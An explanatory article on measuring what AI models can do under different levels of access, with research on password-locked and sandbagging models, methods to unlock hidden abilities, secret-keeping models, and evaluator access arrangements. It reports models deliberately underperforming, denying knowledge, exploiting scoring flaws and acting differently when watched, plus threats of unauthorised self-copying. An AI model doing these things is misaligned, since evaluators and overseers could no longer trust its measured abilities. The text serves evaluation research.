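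Selection can distort an access gap in either direction. Reporting the best prompt's validation score makes the API look better than it is and understates the gap, while reporting whichever saved version of a trained model did best on the test overstates it. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing the prompt or model version on one set of questions and scoring it once on another. Acharya and colleagues did this for their main results, but they compared their scores with other papers' published scores, which were reported without any measure of spread. Their largest lead, 5.1 points over GEPA on AIME 2025, is about one and a half questions out of 30.

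### When the variation is the finding

An average score hides how much results vary between runs, which matters for some purposes. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so on 37% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The 15.5% is the relevant figure for a business that needs dependable fixes, while the 52.9% is more useful to someone asking what the model is able to do.

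*AgentLens* (2026) shows how average scores can hide changes between runs. It ran one coding agent, based on the open model GLM-5.1, five times on the same 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 changed from run to run. The overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because the changes mostly cancelled out.

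An average can hide rare successes. If a model breaks into a test computer twice in 100 attempts, its mean score is 2%, which a report might round to "almost never", but the two successes still prove that the model can do it. A tester should therefore publish the number of successes on each task as well as the overall mean. If there are no successes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Zero successes in n independent attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n, so after 100 failures the true rate could still be 3%.

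Rare successes also need checking by hand. The grader that Ma and colleagues used wrongly passed two of 56 attempts that people had marked as failures. At that rate, a model that never succeeded would appear to succeed three or four times in 100 attempts.

The same reasoning applies to a search that does unusually well. If one GEPA search gains 0.130 and another gains 0.079, a customer should expect a single search to gain the average of the two. But the better prompt still raises the best known black-box score if its advantage holds up on fresh questions.

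## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

Repeating a test shows how noisy a score is, but not how far the score falls short of what the model could do. If a model scores 60% on an ordinary benchmark with every prompt a tester tries, 60% may be its limit, or an untried prompt may raise it to 80%, and the tester can't tell which from the benchmark alone. Some researchers have therefore deliberately hidden an ability in models they built, so they know in advance what a good elicitation method should find.

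### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A tester without the password sees only the weak answers. The researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability, and then work out how much of it an elicitation method recovers:

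recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 50% recovers 75% of the hidden performance.

The password is ordinary text, so an API customer who knew it would get the full score. A password-locked model therefore has almost no access gap in the strict sense. Experiments on it instead measure b and w, the shortfalls of the black-box and white-box searches. Nobody will find a random password by rewording instructions, so b can be very large.

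Greenblatt and colleagues locked five abilities:

- writing code (3,837 problems)
- competition mathematics (12,500 problems)
- explaining what is wrong with a faulty program (3,726 cases)
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge (15,439 questions)
- a toy task in which small networks applied a chain of simple functions to four numbers

For the first four, the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On every task but MMLU, they imitated a model with 1 billion.

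### How many demonstrations it took

Fine-tuning removed most of these locks with very little data. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries two bits and is easy to memorise, while a full solution gives the model many tokens of competent work to imitate.

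Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, but results on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject outside the data used to lock the model were much less effective.

Poor demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could do. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but stayed below their password scores, no matter how many examples they were trained on. On the faulty programs, even training on good reference explanations left the model below its password score, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. It reached that score when it was trained on explanations from the strong model it had learned from.

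A tester may also have no correct solutions but be able to recognise one. To test this case, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt problems, trained it on the best tenth of its answers, and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in all. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on faulty programs. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

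### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. Some of the models had ordinary password locks, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning they had further training intended to make the lock harder to undo. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover multiple-choice performance but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

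In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried other methods on the same kinds of model, built from the base and instruction-following versions of Mistral. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five training runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
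| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Training small changes to selected attention heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

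On the password-locked models, five examples in a prompt beat ordinary fine-tuning by 19 to 34 points. The gap is probably due more to the fine-tuning than to the models, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main fine-tuning experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The method in the last row did much better than ordinary fine-tuning with far fewer trainable parameters. It adjusts only certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and chooses them by how their activity changes when the model underperforms.

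The circuit-broken base model's score depended heavily on the choice of prompt. With five worked examples, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Writing the first words of its reply for it raised the score to 60.8%, higher than any training method did. A tester who tried only worked examples would have measured an access gap of more than 30 points.

The ranking changed again with models that had no lock in their weights but had instructions to underperform. These are MMLU accuracies in per cent, with four demonstrations for each training method:

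| Model | No elicitation | Better of the two prompting methods | LoRA | Small changes to selected heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Training scored 41 and 49 points higher than prompting on two of the models, 12 points higher on another, and three points lower on Qwen3. The large gaps arose partly because the instruction to underperform stayed in the prompt. An API customer who wrote the whole prompt would delete that instruction. Niyigaba and colleagues also did not run a prompt optimiser, so better prompts might have narrowed the gaps.

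### Why steering failed, and a version that worked

Le and colleagues returned to steering, the method that had failed in the Elicitation Game. Their version, reference-grafting, doesn't push an activation a fixed distance. It sets one coordinate of the activation to the value that it has when the model is unlocked:

h ← h − (h·v)v + tv

h is the activation vector, v is a unit vector that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, and t is the typical unlocked coordinate along v. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this coordinate was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised it, accuracy stayed low at first, then climbed steeply around +31. Setting the coordinate to 0 recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to the unlocked value recovered nearly all of it. Le and colleagues think the earlier steering failed because raising the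 coordinate has almost no effect until it reaches the threshold.

Grafting recovered averages of 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models built for the study, and fine-tuning recovered averages of 90% to 103%. These models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the models released with the Elicitation Game, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral versions but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. Grafting also worked on three models with locked coding ability, though less well on a general-purpose one.

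Grafting needs examples of the model's activations when it is performing honestly. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but the honest example in each pair came from using the password. A version that never used the password recovered only about 28%, so a tester without the password should expect much worse results than the headline figures.

Le and colleagues also built a circuit-broken model, on which grafting failed and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since the password brought its accuracy to within four points of the original model's. Fine-tuning did far better on the Mistral base model in the first table, so evidently either circuit-broken models vary in how hard they are to unlock or the two groups' fine-tuning differed.

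Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. On the Elicitation Game's released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers read only the logits of the answer letters. Much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the recovery to 35%.

### Reading a model's internals without training it

People who have a model's weights can train it or inspect its activations for information that its answers leave out. The locked-model experiments are good evidence that training helps, but the evidence for inspection is weaker.

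In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a word that it would never say. Another obeyed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using one elicitation method at a time.

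Two of the methods used only text. The tester either wrote the start of the model's reply and let it continue, or had the model continue a message from the user. Two others, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, used the model's activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the tokens they would predict. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features that people can try to label.

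When the tester asked for the secret directly, the text methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The interpretability tools did better than simply reading the answers but worse than the text methods. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without representing the secret internally, in which case its activations would contain little information about it. Nearly every method did badly on the hidden word, although asking for the word in another language helped.

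In an earlier draft, interpretability tools did much better on the hidden word because the training data contained little apart from the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. Their advantage shrank once the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations. The text methods are also limited, because ordinary APIs don't let customers generate the rest of a user's message.

None of these methods trained the model, so the experiment doesn't show that text methods can replace fine-tuning. Inspecting a model's internals can also help a tester decide where to intervene. Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.0% on MMLU when given five worked examples and told to underperform. Switching off the attention heads that Niyigaba and colleagues had selected raised the score to 47.1%, while switching off random heads gave 24.7%.

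### A case that no researcher built

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this censorship as a more natural test in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from a model without this censorship.

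Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model correctly gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to these subjects, it gave 73%. Those examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning.

Prompting worked well too. The models became more honest when the prompt included sixteen unrelated questions with truthful answers, or when it dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. But having the model continue the user's message, which had worked well on two of the artificial secrets, made the answers worse. Casademunt and colleagues found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders helped. No method removed every falsehood.

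Hidden knowledge may generally be harder to extract than it was in these tests. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly over ones the models always refused, so the facts were already partly accessible.

### Are artificial locks easier to undo?

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that password-locked models are so easy to unlock that success on them is weak evidence about more capable models. Natural underperformance could be harder to overcome. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a lock can depend on one simple condition, while a real model's behaviour may depend on its context in complicated ways. They had also trained their strong models on the locked tasks themselves, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover.

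In their toy task, networks that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that had learned it through later fine-tuning. The number of demonstrations needed was still small.

The way a model learned to underperform also affects which methods work. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the context looked like a test. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of these models' hidden performance. When the underperformance was spread across a longer written answer, ordinary grafting failed on three of four models. A direction found in models instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock.

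*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) examines training with weak demonstrations, which had held back Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning. Sandbagging is the usual term for deliberate underperformance. In tests on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably restored performance. Neither method was reliable alone, according to the summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Fine-tuning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, and reinforcement learning almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

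The combined method also depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment, because a model that could do so could perform well in training and underperform afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, and that these models may have underperformed in a more superficial way than a model that learned to underperform by itself.

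Hidden abilities could also be easier to uncover when they arise naturally than when they are built in for a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a real model might have to reason about whether and how to underperform, which could leave evidence in its reasoning text. Ordinary under-elicitation, where a model is just unused to a format or lacks a good instruction, involves no resistance.

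### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Taylor and colleagues gave a team of testers five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both. The testers ran out of time to try this on one model's weak task, and the researchers confirmed that result later. Even with permission to train, the testers classified only two of the five models correctly.

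Models with hidden abilities were still hard to identify because ordinary models improved too. One gained ten points on GPQA-Diamond after training on a single example, and the testers' reference model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. The testers also kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation, which would have inflated all the gains somewhat.

One deliberately underperforming model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking exercises, but giving it the password had raised its score by only 13. The other 22 or so points must have come from something other than unlocking hidden ability, such as practice with the task's format or new skill. Most models approached 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration. Their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by copying the game they had seen.

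A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model could already do the task. Several checks help to separate a revealed skill from a taught one:

| Check | Result that suggests a revealed skill | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the trained model with the password score | The score rises to about that level and stops | The password may not bring out everything the model can do |
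| Give the same training to a similar model without a lock | That model gains much less | The two models may learn at different rates |
| Train on unrelated material | The score rises anyway | The material may teach a useful general habit, such as following the answer format |
| Train on one or a few examples and test on different problems | Most of the gain comes at once | Copying may be enough to pass |
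| Train on answers no better than the locked model's own | The score rises above the level of those answers | The gain may be small enough to be noise |

In the second check, if a locked model gains 35 points and a similar unlocked one gains 10, the lock plausibly explains about 25 points of the gain, assuming both models had equal room to improve. Greenblatt and colleagues ran the last check, and accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks.

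The number of examples a model needs is another clue to whether training teaches a skill or switches on an existing one. On long-answer tasks, four demonstrations improved the password-locked models nearly as much as 512 did, as expected if training mostly switched on an existing skill. The largest Gemma 2 model in Bornschein and colleagues' experiments, which had no lock, kept improving with fine-tuning well beyond 30 examples. This steady improvement fits teaching better, though an existing skill that is hard to reach could also produce it.

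Real models have no password, so the first check can't be used on them. The experiment on the censored models relied on unrelated training data instead. That works well for facts, because a researcher can confirm that the data don't contain them. Checking this is harder for skills such as programming, since almost any well-reasoned text might teach a little of what the test measures.

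## Judging what a deployed model can do when its weights are hidden

Outsiders can't run most of those checks on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, because they can't train it. They must use its scores through the API to infer what people with more access could do with it.

If a model succeeds at a task through an API, and the success didn't depend on a leaked answer or a trained helper, a thief with the weights could get the same result by sending the model the same text through the same software. A failure doesn't show that the thief would fail too, because the thief can also try things that the tester couldn't. To turn a low score into an upper limit on what the model can do, the tester has to assume something about how much better prompts, better software or training could help, and that assumption often affects the limit more than the score does.

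### A score of 38% against a threshold of 50%

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a certain kind of hacking exercise. An outside tester uses the API to search for the best prompt and scaffold, then tries that combination once on each of 262 new exercises. The model completes 38% of them, with a standard error of 3 points. On three comparable open models, researchers have measured access gaps of 2, 5 and 14 points on similar exercises.

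The one-sided 95% limits on the score are

38 ± 1.645 × 3 ≈ 33% and 43%

The lower limit applies to anyone with at least this much access, so the model can complete at least about 33% of such exercises. The upper limit applies only to this prompt and scaffold, so the tester has to add an allowance for the access gap to set an upper limit on what someone with the weights could achieve.

| Allowance for the access gap | Upper limit (%) | Below the threshold? |
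| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.9 | Yes |
| 2 points | 44.9 | Yes |
| 5 points | 47.9 | Yes |
| 7 points (the average of the three) | 49.9 | Barely |
| 14 points | 56.9 | No |

The tester therefore can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold. Any gap above about 7 points would put it over, and a tester who used the average gap would conclude that the model falls short by a tenth of a point.

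More exercises wouldn't settle the matter, because adding the 14-point allowance to the 38% API score gives 52% even without noise. With that allowance and the same standard error, the API score would have had to be about 31% or lower to clear the model. The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because if its gap is only 2 or 5 points, the best estimate of its full performance is 40% or 43%.

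Even 14 points is not a worst case. Suppose the hidden model is like a fourth draw from the same population as the three open ones. Each of the four is then equally likely to have the largest gap, so there is a one-in-four chance that the hidden model's gap exceeds 14 points. Getting that chance down to 5% would take 19 open models. The 14-point figure is also a difference between two noisy scores. If it has a standard error of 3 points of its own, the upper limit becomes

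52 + 1.645 × √(3² + 3²) ≈ 59%

### Why a borrowed gap may not fit

Leaving noise aside, the best score that anyone could reach with the hidden model's weights is

API score + b + G

where b is the shortfall of the tester's black-box search and G the true access gap. A gap measured on an open model is G + b − w, with w the shortfall of the white-box search, so even if the two models were alike and both teams searched equally hard for prompts, the borrowed figure would be too small by w.

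The searches are unlikely to be equally hard. A researcher with an open model can run thousands of rollouts to improve a prompt, while the tester pays for each request to the hidden model and may hit rate limits. The tester's b is then larger than the one built into the borrowed gap. Refusals can widen the difference if the public model declines some exercises that the open models attempted.

Percentage points may also be the wrong unit for measuring the gain from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning took the open model from 60% to 74%, it removed 35% of the errors. Removing the same share of the hidden model's errors would raise the upper limit from 43% to 63%. If the open model instead went from 20% to 34%, also a gain of 14 points, fine-tuning removed only 17.5% of the errors, which would raise the limit to 53%. In the experiments by Bornschein and colleagues, the share of errors removed was steadier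 across model sizes than the gain in points, but they tested only one set of tasks and one family of models.

The gap borrowed from an open model could also be far too large. A frontier model's developer may have already trained it for months on programming and security problems, so further training by an outsider might add almost nothing. An open model without such training would gain more. The best evidence would be the gap measured on the same developer's previous model, but only the developer can supply that measurement.

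### Who might use the model, and how

An access gap matters only if someone who could cause harm has the extra access. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* starts from this point. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper limit on particular models' scores on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds practice tasks that resemble the real danger, gets the model to do as well as it can on them, and extrapolates to the real danger.

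The 50% threshold in the example is based on an implicit extrapolation that a model that completes half of the exercises could do serious damage to real networks. The threshold may be too cautious if real networks are much better defended than the exercises, or too lax if the exercises leave out something that real attackers have, such as help from a human expert.

| Who might cause harm | What they can do | What a good API test leaves out |
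| --- | --- | --- |
| An API customer | Write prompts, add tools, try repeatedly | More skilled or patient users, and later scaffolds |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Also train the model on chosen examples | The effect of that training |
| A thief with the weights | Use any method, for as long as they like | All white-box methods, including ones that nobody has invented yet |
| The developer's staff, or its AI agents | Use unreleased versions inside the company | Those versions, and the controls around them |

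If the developer serves the model only through its API, offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure, there is a good case that an API test is enough. No customer can use white-box methods, so the test doesn't need to measure what those methods could add. The tester only needs to search for prompts at least as well as an attacker would.

Redwood Research treats that as a comparison of labour and skill. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, might have 100 full-time members, which is more than the likely number of lone-wolf terrorists, and each tester is probably more skilled than a terrorist. The wider open-source community is more capable than any red team, but it publishes its methods, so the red team can use them as soon as a terrorist can. If the tester in the example had a team this strong, the upper limit would be 43% plus a small allowance, and the model would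 pass. GPT-6 Astra meets two of the three conditions because its customers can't fine-tune it, and the third depends on OpenAI's security.

Access to the model can change after the test, though. Theft is the worst case, because a thief can train the model and the developer can't revoke that access. A provider can also open a fine-tuning service later. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators when customers will be able to fine-tune the model.

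Even if nobody changes the weights, customers will find better prompts and build better scaffolds. In the example, a gain of only 12 points would reach the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold. Redwood Research recommends testing the model under conditions like today's and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond, for instance by restricting the service. It doesn't work for weights that are already public or stolen. The developer would have to forecast what everyone in machine learning might do with them, and no red team can try everything the whole field might try.

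Testing a model through its API after release is too late to catch harm that happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or interfere with the training of its successor.

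### When the model itself holds back

So far the question has been whether an attacker could get more out of the model than the tester did. Redwood Research separates this from the possibility that the model does worse in the test than it will in use, with nobody trying to improve it. It gives three possible causes:

- The model may deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks (sandbagging).
- It may be averse to harmful tasks even after training meant to make it helpful with everything.
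- It may imitate how a person would respond instead of working out the best approach.

The usual remedy is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with all requests. This should remove any reluctance that also appears during that training. If a model resists dangerous requests in general, developers can include some in the training and correct it. But if it holds back only on the few tasks that matter most strategically, this behavior may never appear in training, in which case prompting the helpful-only version won't reveal the ability.

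Redwood's author thought models of the time weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging, but that judgement long predates the current generation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites later joint work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight.

Two of Redwood's checks for sandbagging need only API access. A tester can see whether the model falls below the trend set by smaller or older models, and whether it fails easy exercises while solving harder ones. If three earlier models completed 15%, 27% and 40% of the exercises, and the newest, which is better at everything else, completed 38%, the tester would have reason to investigate. But many abilities don't improve smoothly, so comparing a model with the trend gives only weak evidence for or against sandbagging.

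Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is a stronger remedy, as the experiments on locked models showed, but it still doesn't guarantee an upper limit on what the model can do. In one of Redwood's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, one of which is colluding with another model. If the model holds back only on collusion, training on the first five tasks may never correct it.

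Training also needs a signal that punishes underperformance, because the best strategy for a model may be quite unlike a person's, and people can't demonstrate a strategy they wouldn't think of. According to the post, AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy those experts might do worse than one that used its own methods.

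Redwood accepts some remaining underperformance if the evaluator leaves a safety margin. In the terms used here, an evaluator can clear a model only if

score + noise + access gap + later improvements < threshold

In the example, the score and the noise account for 43 of the 50 points, which leaves at most 7 for the access gap and later improvements combined. If weight theft isn't a concern, all 7 points are available for better prompts and scaffolds. If it is, a 5-point access gap would leave 2 points for any improvements the field might invent while the stolen copy is in use.

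### Three access levels and the EU Code

What the developer provides determines how much of this uncertainty an evaluator can remove. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover information about the model and the time allowed for testing. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Text in and out, before release; earlier checkpoints; a helpful-only version; raw reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; sampling settings; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom error function; full access to the filters |
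| Information | Outline of the training data; system prompt; assertions about internal test results | Detailed account of internal test methods; tool settings | Detailed breakdown of the data; full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or a release decision that depends on the result |
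| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

An ordinary API key gives less access than AL1. At AL1, the tester in the example could find out whether refusals or safety filters had lowered the 38% result. Measuring most of the access gap would require AL2, the first level that allows fine-tuning.

The bottom row concerns the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, although it names the three standards in the table. Charnock and colleagues matched these standards to access levels using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. They note that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" isn't necessarily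 enough to comply.

They consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models under the Code, partly because the Code already requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with those versions' reasoning, when monitoring a model after release. They argue that providing the same versions for a full risk assessment should cost about as much and create similar security risks. For AL3, they cite a provision on reducing the risk that evaluators under-elicit a model or fail to detect sandbagging.

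Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. A short deadline therefore increases b, the black-box shortfall, whatever the level of access.

More access also brings security risks. Someone who sees log-probabilities may work out details of the model's architecture, and someone with access to activations and gradients might recover parts of the model or even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. If records of how an evaluator got past the safeguards leaked, they would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them.

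Most of the precautions Charnock and colleagues suggest, such as expiring accounts, activity logs, non-disclosure agreements and supervised rooms on site, are standard in other industries. They require time from experienced staff, who may be too busy just before a release. A long evaluation can delay the release or produce results for a version the developer has since changed. A single point of contact and a common standard for evaluations would reduce the negotiation needed.

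In January 2026 they judged AL2 to be clearly within reach of frontier companies, citing examples of earlier access and practice in other industries. They give no figure for the costs. The judgement seems reasonable for fine-tuning, since OpenAI had once let outside evaluators train its models on the evaluators' own data.

### Options short of handing over the weights

An evaluator can learn much more than an API shows without receiving a copy of the model. The easiest step is to provide log-probabilities, which reduce sampling noise. They would do little for the tester in the example, whose problem is the access gap rather than noise.

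A helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, would help more if the model declined many of the exercises. Suppose the model completed 38% of the exercises and refused 15%, which the tester counted as failures. Its success rate on the exercises it attempted was 38/85, or about 45%. If it could have completed every exercise it refused, its overall rate would be 53%. Testing a helpful-only version would measure the overall rate directly instead of leaving a range of 38% to 53%. Charnock and colleagues add that raw reasoning can help distinguish a refusal, or an apparent lack of effort, from a real inability.

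The developer could also run the fine-tuning without sharing the weights. The evaluator supplies training examples but keeps the test exercises private, the developer trains the model, and the evaluator tests the result through the API. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the example scores 43%, again with a standard error of 3 points. The upper limit is now about 48%, which is about 2 points below the threshold and leaves a small margin for any performance the training failed to bring out. The evaluator no longer has to add a gap measured on another model.

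This works only if the developer trains the model properly, and a developer who wants to release it has little reason to try hard. The evaluator should therefore agree the number of runs and settings beforehand, and ask for the results of every run. The evaluator could also include, as a control, a harmless skill that similar open models readily learn from the same number of examples. If the hidden model doesn't learn it either, the training probably failed, and the score on the dangerous task means little. Even a small training run may be worthwhile, since a few correct demonstrations unlocked many of the password-locked models.

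For tests that need activations or gradients, the developer can provide a special API that runs the calculations on its own servers, or let the evaluator work on site. They could also use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware that runs a program while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. In principle, the developer could load the model and the evaluator could load the test questions without either seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time.

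### METR at Anthropic

Since those proposals appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that several people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the team's internal tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

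METR has already used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question no API test could answer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

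The non-public data supported a more cautious view of the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the research-speed estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

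Anthropic had broad redaction rights in this assessment, which METR describes as covering any non-public information in the post. By contrast, Anthropic's October announcement, as Сизов quotes it, limits required redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI had supported outside tests of early model checkpoints since GPT-4, and the new pilot brings outside staff into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

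Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which, depending on their task, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible.

| Assessor | Task | Access described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and tools for its own tests |
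| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and test rollouts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and past transcripts |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

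Goodfire's work includes access to internals. That is a change since January, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and its task is to help with training, not to estimate the most a finished model could do.

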